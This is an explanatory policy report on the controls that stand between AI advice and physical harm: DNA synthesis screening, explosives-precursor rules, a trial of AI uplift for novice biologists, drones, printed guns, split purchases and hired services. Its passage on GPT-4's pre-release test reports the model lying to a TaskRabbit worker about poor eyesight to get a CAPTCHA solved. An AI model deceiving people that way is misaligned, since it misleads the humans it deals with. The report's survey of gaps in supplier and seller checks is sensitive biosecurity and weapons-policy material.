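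Britain has guidance on screening synthetic DNA but no law requiring it. The government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* addresses everyone who supplies or uses synthetic DNA in the country, and a government policy paper confirms that it is voluntary. In August 2026, The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that ministers were considering a legal duty to screen, possibly by amending existing laws.

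The EU has no common rule on screening yet. The proposed Biotech Act, as published by the Council of the European Union, describes national rules as "divergent or absent". The Commission proposed the act on 16 December 2025, and the European Parliament's *European Biotech Act* (2025) explains that Parliament and the Council must both agree to it. The act would introduce duties to screen and report and cover benchtop synthesisers, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. By mid-2026 ministers had agreed their position on a companion directive, as ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* reported, but the screening rules are in the separate regulation.

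RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares the same three options: guidance, a condition of funding and a general duty. The American condition may affect more suppliers than its wording suggests. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers will adopt American standards to keep their American customers. That would help with large international companies, but a small supplier with only local customers would have no reason to change.

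*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. It wants more than 80% of the companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesisers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 90% of the companies that screen could recognise these sequences, an order sent to a company at random would meet an effective check about 72% of the time.

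Screening by DNA suppliers is weaker than it sounds if a rejected customer can try another company, as someone can after an AI system refuses him. But a supplier may report the first attempt to the police, so each further attempt increases the risk of arrest. Monrad and colleagues also want companies and governments to limit what they disclose about individual suppliers so that a malicious customer can't tell which might accept his order. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the screening works.

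### Controls on chemicals

In July 2011, one man killed eight people in Oslo with a home-made bomb. The EU first restricted sales of explosives precursors, chemicals that can be used to make such bombs, in 2013, and adopted stricter rules in Regulation 2019/1148. Shops may not sell the most sensitive of these chemicals to the public above a set concentration. Member states can license exceptions after considering the applicant's need for the chemical and any criminal record. Business customers must show who they are, what trade they are in and what they want the chemical for. For a wider range of products, sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

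This is one of the few checkpoints that are mandatory, apply to small private purchases and require the seller to ask some customers about their purpose. Below the concentration limit, it depends on a shop assistant noticing something odd. It covers only explosives, though Britain also requires members of the public to have a licence for certain poisons.

The American chemical-facility programme was meant to protect large stocks from thieves and saboteurs. From 2007, companies that stored certain chemicals above set quantities had to report this to the Department of Homeland Security, and those with the highest risk had to write security plans and vet their staff against a terrorism database. Congress let the department's authority expire in July 2023, so the remaining measures are voluntary. Even while the programme was in force, it regulated storage sites, so it didn't cover what private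 customers bought in shops.

AI systems have already played some part in this kind of violence. In January 2025, police in Las Vegas said that a man who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. Seven people had minor injuries. OpenAI said the answers contained only public information, so the case doesn't show that he needed AI.

### Tacit knowledge

Laboratory work depends on many judgements that are hard to learn from written instructions, such as whether cells look healthy or whether one's hands have contaminated a sample. Someone who has never made bread has the same problem with the instruction to knead dough until it feels right. Experienced biologists often can't put this tacit knowledge fully into words, and they usually teach it by standing next to a student at the bench.

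In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. The scientists were experienced and nobody was trying to stop them, but Collins found that no group succeeded from published descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

The need for tacit knowledge can therefore prevent an attack even when nobody examines the plan or refuses a request. A malicious student can't get around this barrier with forged papers, and it works just as well in a country with no laws on the subject. But no government can strengthen it after an attack, and it hinders honest students as much as dangerous ones. It can also weaken without any public decision, for example when someone publishes a good instructional video.

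Past attacks give some support to the idea that skill matters. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and members with scientific training, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. In 2001, letters containing dangerous bacteria killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them, but he died before any trial, and a later review found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't settle the matter. If the FBI is right, the sender had passed the checks on laboratory staff and had the practical skill that most people lack.

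### A trial with 153 novices

Biology tests for AI systems consist mostly of written questions, so they reveal little about whether an untrained person could do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruiting 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject.

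The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with every AI tool that the researchers knew of blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

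The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks, which four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) achieved. The difference was far from statistically significant.

The AI group did better on some other measures. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further in them, but not noticeably more of them finished.

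Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the idea that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What nine successes can show

Only nine participants completed the central tasks, so a few people could have changed the result. If three more members of the AI group had succeeded, its rate would have been 9.1%, almost 40% higher than the internet group's. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. At the much lower rates they found, they calculate that a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

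The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, this corresponds to a success rate of about 1.6% to 17% with AI. The result is compatible with AI lowering the success rate, having no effect, or more than doubling it. It is evidence against a very large effect, because the trial would almost certainly have detected it if AI had enabled half the participants to succeed.

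Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any improvement. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had planned to report. It suggests a modest uplift for these users and these models.

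Without AI, five of 76 people with hardly any training completed the central tasks in eight weeks, with only the internet to help them. A barrier that stops 93% of novices is strong if a handful of people try, but less reassuring if thousands do. However, the researchers had supplied the laboratory and materials, set the goals and simplified some of the work. Participants did separate tasks rather than a whole project, and they worked on a stand-in virus that isn't known to cause disease. Success in the trial is therefore a long way from the ability to make a weapon.

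Most of the models were those available in June 2025, although GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks. A later analysis of the participants' chats by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Novices often couldn't tell when the models were wrong. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than those without it, but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones. Wrong advice, as well as a lack of tacit knowledge, therefore held participants back. This matters for forecasts because developers can correct wrong advice in the next model, whereas people may take longer to learn practical skills.

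In RAND's hacking challenges, newer AI agents succeeded where chatbots had been little help. Biology is unlikely to change in quite the same way, because an agent on a laptop can't handle samples. The user still has to do the manual work himself or hire a laboratory to do it.

### What the developers report

AI companies began to treat their models as possible biological risks before the trial started. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

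The Opus 4 series was among the models in the trial. Anthropic may still have been right to be careful, because the trial couldn't rule out a doubling of novices' success, and waiting for proof could mean acting too late. But in a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks, about five times the actual figure.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June 2026, concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The phrase "well-resourced" suggests that money, staff and equipment still determine who could use the model's advice. The finding doesn't rule out that the model could also help a lone actor.

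Companies write these assessments about their own products and withhold some of the evidence because it could help an attacker. Outside checks are rare. SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and describes its review as the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

### Whether the buffer will last

One can read this evidence as a sign that practical obstacles provide real protection. Most novices failed even when given a laboratory, materials and eight weeks of paid time. A lone actor would have to arrange all of that himself, partly through suppliers who may check him, and then combine the steps into a single project. Anthropic's reference to well-resourced actors also supports this reading, and Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest that even resources may not be enough.

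The other reading is that the buffer is shrinking. Participants with AI got further, and wrong advice was one of the things that stopped them. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems specialised in biology that make fewer errors, and they expect users to get better at using AI for help. They warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Better instructions, perhaps with a camera that lets the model see what the user is doing, could replace some of a teacher's help at the bench. A *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article listed by Homeland Security Newswire reports that many hurdles remain, but that one expert expects the risk to be much greater within a year unless somebody intervenes.

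The two readings differ mainly about the future, and they have different consequences for the checks on suppliers. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of attackers get the materials they need and 6% of those also have enough skill. Out of 1,000 attempts, 6 would succeed. If AI raised the second figure to 60%, 60 would succeed, and suppliers would have to cut the first figure to 1% to get back to 6. DNA screening and chemical controls therefore become more important as skill becomes easier to get. A government that relies on the skill barrier today may need stricter checks at short notice, but the American rules on DNA took 18 months to replace and will need almost another year to come fully into force.

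Nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models. If a repeat found that 30% of novices with AI completed the central tasks while the internet group stayed near 6%, it would be hard to keep treating lack of skill as a dependable obstacle. We still wouldn't know how many of them could have obtained the materials, a step that Hong and colleagues deliberately left out of their test.

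## Cheap hardware, small purchases and hired services

Someone who orders synthetic DNA or a strong chemical may have to explain how they plan to use it. Buyers of drones, 3D printers and electronic parts rarely do, although people can use these goods to hurt others and an AI system can explain how to combine them.

### What a card payment reveals

A private buyer has no purchasing office and deals only with a shop and a bank. The bank looks for signs of a stolen card and checks that the customer has enough money or credit. It sees the shop's name, the type of business and the amount, but usually not the item. Since 2025, card payments at gun shops in California have carried their own code, which might help a bank notice unusual spending, although it identifies only the shop and not the items bought. Several other states have banned the code.

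Ordinary procurement controls don't cover purchases made with a personal card. A check exists only where lawmakers require one for a particular product, and it may come before the sale, before use or only after harm has occurred.

| Item | Check on the buyer before purchase | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| Drone under 250 grams, flown for fun (US) | None | None |
| Heavier drone (US) | None | Online registration |
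| Drone of 100 grams or more (UK) | None | Theory test, and usually registration |
| Gun from a licensed dealer (US) | Background check | No general federal check |
| Gun printed at home for one's own use (US) | None | None under federal law for most types |
| 3D printer (US) | None | None yet; two states may require blocking software |

### Drones

American law makes the person who flies a drone, not the shop that sells it, responsible for registering it. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *How to Register Your Drone*, anyone aged 13 or over can register online for $5 by giving an address, a phone number and the drone's details. The drone must also comply with Remote ID, a signal that identifies it and shows its position in flight.

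The registration form has no question about the purpose of the flight, and no official reviews the owner's plans, so registration doesn't screen out dangerous uses. It helps the police trace a drone after an incident if the owner followed the rules. The 250-gram threshold for registration doesn't measure danger. IEEE Spectrum reports that the task force behind it asked the FAA to use it only for registration, because the task force was not claiming that heavier drones were less safe.

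Britain lowered its own weight threshold for drones from 250 to 100 grams on 1 January 2026. The CAA, the civil aviation regulator, expected the change to affect up to 500,000 people, who now have to pass a free theory test before flying. According to the CAA's *Getting what you need to fly legally*, most must also register as operators, unless their drone weighs less than 250 grams and has no camera. The test can stop a careless beginner from flying legally but has little effect on someone who plans to break the law anyway.

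The EU is considering a check that would be harder to ignore because it would be built into the drone. In February, the European Commission announced a plan against malicious drones (*Commission publishes the Action Plan on Drone and Counter-Drone Security*, 2026). Unmanned Airspace reports that the Commission wants operators of drones weighing 100 grams or more to register, and wants drones to stay on the ground until someone enters an operator number. However, the number would show only who the operator claims to be.

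The newest American rules do affect sales, but they depend on who made the drone. Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones* (2026) explains that since 13 October the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has refused to authorise devices that contain certain electronics from companies on a national-security list. Online marketplaces must also display each device's FCC number. Another proposal would end the import and marketing of already authorised models from nine companies. sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) stresses that people could keep flying the drones they own. These rules give sellers no information about the buyer, who can choose a permitted brand.

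Export controls on drones, by contrast, have loosened. Mondaq's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls For Drones* (2026) describes an August rule that raised one licensing threshold from 30 minutes of flight to three hours. The Commerce Department reasoned that the old limits no longer served much purpose because commercial drones were so widely available, but it kept its controls on military customers. When a product is sold worldwide, one country's export controls mostly burden its own sellers.

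A cheap drone can cause expensive disruption. In December 2018, reported sightings near Gatwick Airport led to the cancellation of about 1,000 flights and affected about 140,000 passengers. The police never identified a culprit, and some people doubt there was a drone. The disruption came more from the airport's caution than from anything a drone could carry.

### Printed guns

American federal law requires checks on people who buy guns from dealers, but not on most people who make their own. *Privately Made Firearms*, published by the federal firearms agency (ATF), explains that an individual may print a gun without registering it or giving it a serial number, as long as it is detectable. People don't need a licence to make a gun solely for personal use. The ATF does require a tax payment and advance approval for certain weapons, including machine guns and silencers, but this check depends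 on the maker applying.

Kits of gun parts used to offer another way around the background check. A 2022 rule extended gun dealers' duties to companies that sell kits buyers can readily turn into a working gun. These companies need a licence and must check buyers, record sales and put serial numbers on the guns. Seven Supreme Court justices upheld the rule in March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* notes that kits requiring more expertise or special tools may fall outside the rule. AI systems could weaken this threshold, because their advice may help a beginner complete a kit that would have been too difficult in 2022. The rule may also change, as the ATF was still reviewing it in May 2026, according to its *New Era of Reform Questions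 and Answers*.

A 3D printer can make gun parts without a kit. Lieb (2026) reports in *‘It’s not going to work’* that the number of printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, and that some cost only a few hundred dollars. Eleven states generally prohibit printed guns, and six more require serial numbers. In 2026, Colorado passed a law against knowingly printing guns or their components. Thubron, in *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*, contrasts this law with California's attempt to control the printer itself. Because private printing isn't monitored, a ban mostly allows punishment after the printing is done.

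New York and California have new laws meant to stop 3D printers from making gun parts. Software would compare each design with a library of gun parts, much as DNA suppliers compare orders with known pathogens. Governor Hochul signed New York's law on 27 May, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. Its requirement can't take effect before 2029, and will be delayed further if an expert group finds the technology isn't ready. California's governor signed that state's law in September along with nine other gun bills, listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026).

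California's requirement may never take effect. *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) explains that it depends on ASTM International, a private standards body, publishing a suitable standard. By July 2027 the state's Department of Justice must start checking every three months whether ASTM has done so. If the department then finds the technology feasible, it has 24 months to issue guidance or regulations, and the sales restriction begins a year later. If the department made that finding on 1 July 2027 and took the full 24 months, the restriction would begin in mid-2030. If no standard exists by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

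People in the industry disagree about whether blocking can work. A company that develops shape-recognition software told Lieb its software was ready for this use. The head of the Association of 3D Printing supports both laws but expects them to fail because criminals will alter the designs or print elsewhere. Stricter software would block more guns but also more harmless pipes and wall hooks. Neither sales requirement would by itself add the software to printers people already own.

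Homemade guns have done much more demonstrated harm than privately owned drones. Police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in crimes and reported them to federal authorities in 2017, and nearly 27,500 in 2023. These counts don't separate printed guns from kits. The ATF links 692 homicides or attempted homicides to the roughly 45,000 suspected homemade guns that police reported from 2016 to 2021. But a printed gun isn't deadlier than a bought one. It mainly arms people who would fail a background check, and since the designs are already online, an AI system adds little beyond help with the printing.

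### Two bombings in 2025

Officials have described two American bombings in which the attacker consulted a chatbot. In one, Matthew Livelsberger, an Army special forces sergeant, was responsible for the Las Vegas explosion on New Year's Day. He shot himself just before his vehicle blew up. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that he asked about quantities of explosives, where to buy fireworks and how to get a phone without giving his identity. The sheriff called this a "game-changer" and, according to MPR News (2025), told reporters it was the first case he knew of in the country in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device.

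Fortune (2025) reports that the explosion did virtually no damage to the hotel, although the sheriff thought Livelsberger had planned something worse. Scripps News quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT gave him public information and warned him against harmful or illegal activities. Officials listed his questions but didn't show what difference the answers made, and a soldier with his training is a poor test of how much AI helps an attacker. The sheriff also said he didn't believe any agency could have flagged the questions, which left OpenAI as the only outsider with access to them before the attack.

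In May 2025 Guy Bartkus, aged 25, detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed himself and injured four people, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025), and left the clinic's building in ruins. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* states that records from an AI chat application show him researching explosives in January. It doesn't claim that he needed the application to find this information.

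Bartkus also had human help, if the charges are right. Prosecutors accused Daniel Park of supplying him with 270 pounds of a chemical that can be used to make explosives. Park stayed with Bartkus for two weeks, and during that time they ran experiments in a garage. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025) reports that Park had bought the chemical online several times since October 2022, more than two years before the recorded chat, so the AI system is unlikely to have started the plan. Park died in federal custody in June (KIRO 7), so no court tested the allegations.

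American law could have required a check on his purchase. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to register buyers and sellers of this chemical. The department proposed rules in 2011 but never put them into force. European rules on explosives precursors show that such a check is possible even for small purchases.

AI systems may help more with choosing a target than with building a device. Researchers at the University of Nebraska at Omaha tested what people could learn about infrastructure from free satellite images and public data. The Omaha World-Herald reports that even low-skill users could identify basic features of a site, and that generative AI let them draw more sophisticated conclusions. This preparation requires no purchase, so no seller can notice it. But the study examined planning, and a person with a plan still has to get to the site and do the damage.

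### Large projects in small pieces

The plans described so far are small. A person with a larger plan can try to make it look small by splitting it into parts that each fall below a threshold.

Lawmakers and judges have dealt for decades with projects that are split up to avoid scrutiny. Under American environmental law, an agency may not divide one project into segments to avoid a full review. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled against the agency that licenses gas pipelines because it had reviewed four upgrades to the same line separately. The upgrades were connected and built in quick succession, so the court wanted a single study of their combined effects. This protection has weakened since the White House rescinded the written NEPA regulations and the Supreme Court, in the 2025 railway case, told judges to defer more to agencies on how broad a review should be.

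Some rules even count the pieces of a project separately. When the Army Corps applies the limits of its general permits to a road or pipeline, it treats each crossing of a stream or wetland that is far from the others as its own project. A long pipeline can therefore affect a lot of wetland in total without exceeding the limit at any one crossing.

Banking law is stricter. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, and anyone who splits a payment to avoid the report commits a crime, even if the money has no link to any other crime. Dennis Hastert, a former speaker of the House of Representatives, pleaded guilty to this in 2015. After his bank asked about some large withdrawals, he took out $952,000 in 106 smaller ones, averaging just under $9,000.

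Both rules work only if somebody can see the parts together. The pipeline company had to apply to the same agency four times, so the agency could see the connection in its own files. A bank can add up a customer's withdrawals because they all come from his accounts, and it must report suspicious patterns even when each amount is below the limit. A shop that sells one drone or one bag of chemicals doesn't know what the customer bought elsewhere, and no authority collects records of ordinary sales.

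Requiring a licence doesn't by itself stop a buyer from splitting a large purchase into small orders. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, used three fictitious companies to test the controls on radioactive material. Two failed to get a licence, but the third received one for a small quantity. Sellers then agreed to orders that were each below the limit for stricter security but exceeded it in total. The investigators never took delivery. They recommended tracking small quantities more closely and requiring sellers to verify licences with the regulator, which would let one authority see the separate orders.

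Splitting a purchase into small orders raises the planner's risk of being reported if sellers pay attention to small orders. If each seller independently has a 5% chance of reporting a purchase, the chance of at least one report rises from 5% with one purchase to about 64% with 20. If sellers examine only orders above the threshold, the planner can make any number of smaller ones without this risk. A duty to report suspicious purchases of any size, as the EU has for explosives precursors, therefore works better against splitting than a lower threshold does.

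A planner can also avoid needing a lender by using the proceeds of a small project to pay for a large one. A typical cryptocurrency theft, at about $219,000, would buy a lot of equipment. United Nations investigators have long reported that North Korea uses stolen cryptocurrency to help pay for its weapons programmes. A thief still has to convert the cryptocurrency into money that suppliers accept, and exchanges may ask who he is. The money also doesn't remove the need for permits, since a building without planning consent is equally illegal and visible however its owner paid for it.

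### Work done by somebody else

Instead of buying equipment, a client can pay a firm that already has it. The firm holds the licences and employs trained staff, so the client doesn't need his own permit or the practical skill that most of the novices in the biology trial lacked. But the staff may recognise what he wants and refuse.

Contract laboratories do experiments and tests for drug companies, universities and start-ups. In the most automated ones, known as cloud laboratories, clients send instructions over the internet and robots do much of the work. A laboratory will normally sign a contract with the client, arrange payment and ask what any samples contain, mainly to protect its staff and make sure it is paid. American law places no general know-your-customer duty on these firms. They must follow the rules on controlled agents, and many will have their orders screened when they buy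 DNA, but if a request involves neither, the laboratory's own policy may be the only check on the client. An experienced scientist who reads the request is a better check than a loan officer, but an automated system will carry out any valid instructions unless somebody has programmed it to look for danger.

Contract manufacturers work from drawings, and a machine shop can recognise a gun barrel from its drawing but can learn little about the purpose of a bracket or a circuit board. In 2015 the federal firearms agency ruled that a business needs a manufacturer's licence if it machines gun frames for customers, even if the customer presses the button on its equipment. The personal-use exception therefore doesn't extend to a hired workshop. Most other goods have no equivalent rule apart from export controls, so the manufacturer decides which jobs to refuse.

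Online marketplaces make it easy to hire strangers for errands. They tend to check workers more than customers, since a worker may enter someone's home. TaskRabbit, for example, runs background checks on workers, while a customer mainly needs a way to pay. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people and book them for physical tasks such as collecting a parcel or photographing a place. A worker on such a site may not know whether the instructions come from a person or a program, or what the task is for.

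Workers who ask about a job can't easily verify the answer. In a safety test before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the model sought help from a TaskRabbit worker with a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, but solved the puzzle after the model claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers had set up the test and handled some of the steps, so it didn't show that GPT-4 could hire people unaided.

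Human planners have exploited the same weakness with far worse results. In 2017, two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, with a nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur airport. They said they had thought they were acting in a prank show. Malaysian prosecutors later dropped the murder charges against both, though one pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. North Korean agents had supplied the poison and spent weeks preparing the women. A lone actor could copy the deception more easily than they could obtain a nerve agent.

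Dividing work among several firms hides its purpose better than hiring one, but somebody has to specify each piece, check it and put the pieces together. This takes much of the skill that the client hoped to do without. An AI system could write the specifications, perhaps well, but it can't tell from a written report whether a part fits or a sample has spoiled. Each firm also keeps invoices and correspondence, which the police can use after an attack, or before it if an employee becomes suspicious.

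### Limits on a single person's reach

The physical plans that face no checks use small numbers of ordinary goods, or tools the person already has. They include flying a small drone where drones aren't allowed, printing a gun in most states, and damaging exposed equipment by hand. Larger plans avoid checks only if nobody notices that their parts are connected, or if the people the planner hires don't ask the right questions.

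Goods and services that can be bought or hired with few checks can still be used to cause serious harm. In July 2016 a man killed 86 people in Nice with a rented lorry. A rental company checks a driving licence and takes a deposit, and the danger of a lorry is obvious without help from an AI system. Many cities have since put barriers around crowded places, which protect people without anyone having to guess a driver's intentions.

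Even so, a lone actor would find it harder to scale up an attack that relies on hardware than one that relies on software. A program costs almost nothing to copy, so an attack that works on one computer may work on thousands. Ten times as many drones cost about ten times as much, and somebody has to store, charge, transport and launch them. A hundred drones at $500 each would cost $50,000 and fill a van. Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 used 117 small drones to hit aircraft worth far more than the drones. But an intelligence service spent about 18 months preparing the attack, and much of that time went into getting the drones into Russia unnoticed.

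Software could loosen one of these limits, because a program can steer many drones at once while a person can steer only one by hand. American regulators have started to treat this ability as a reason for control. An FCC proposal, which drew more than 3,800 comments according to Holland & Knight, would ban the import and marketing of foreign-made "military-grade" drones, including models that can fly as a swarm. Sales rules based on what a machine can do are rare, but this one would leave American-made swarming drones on the market and wouldn't require buyers to explain what they want them for.
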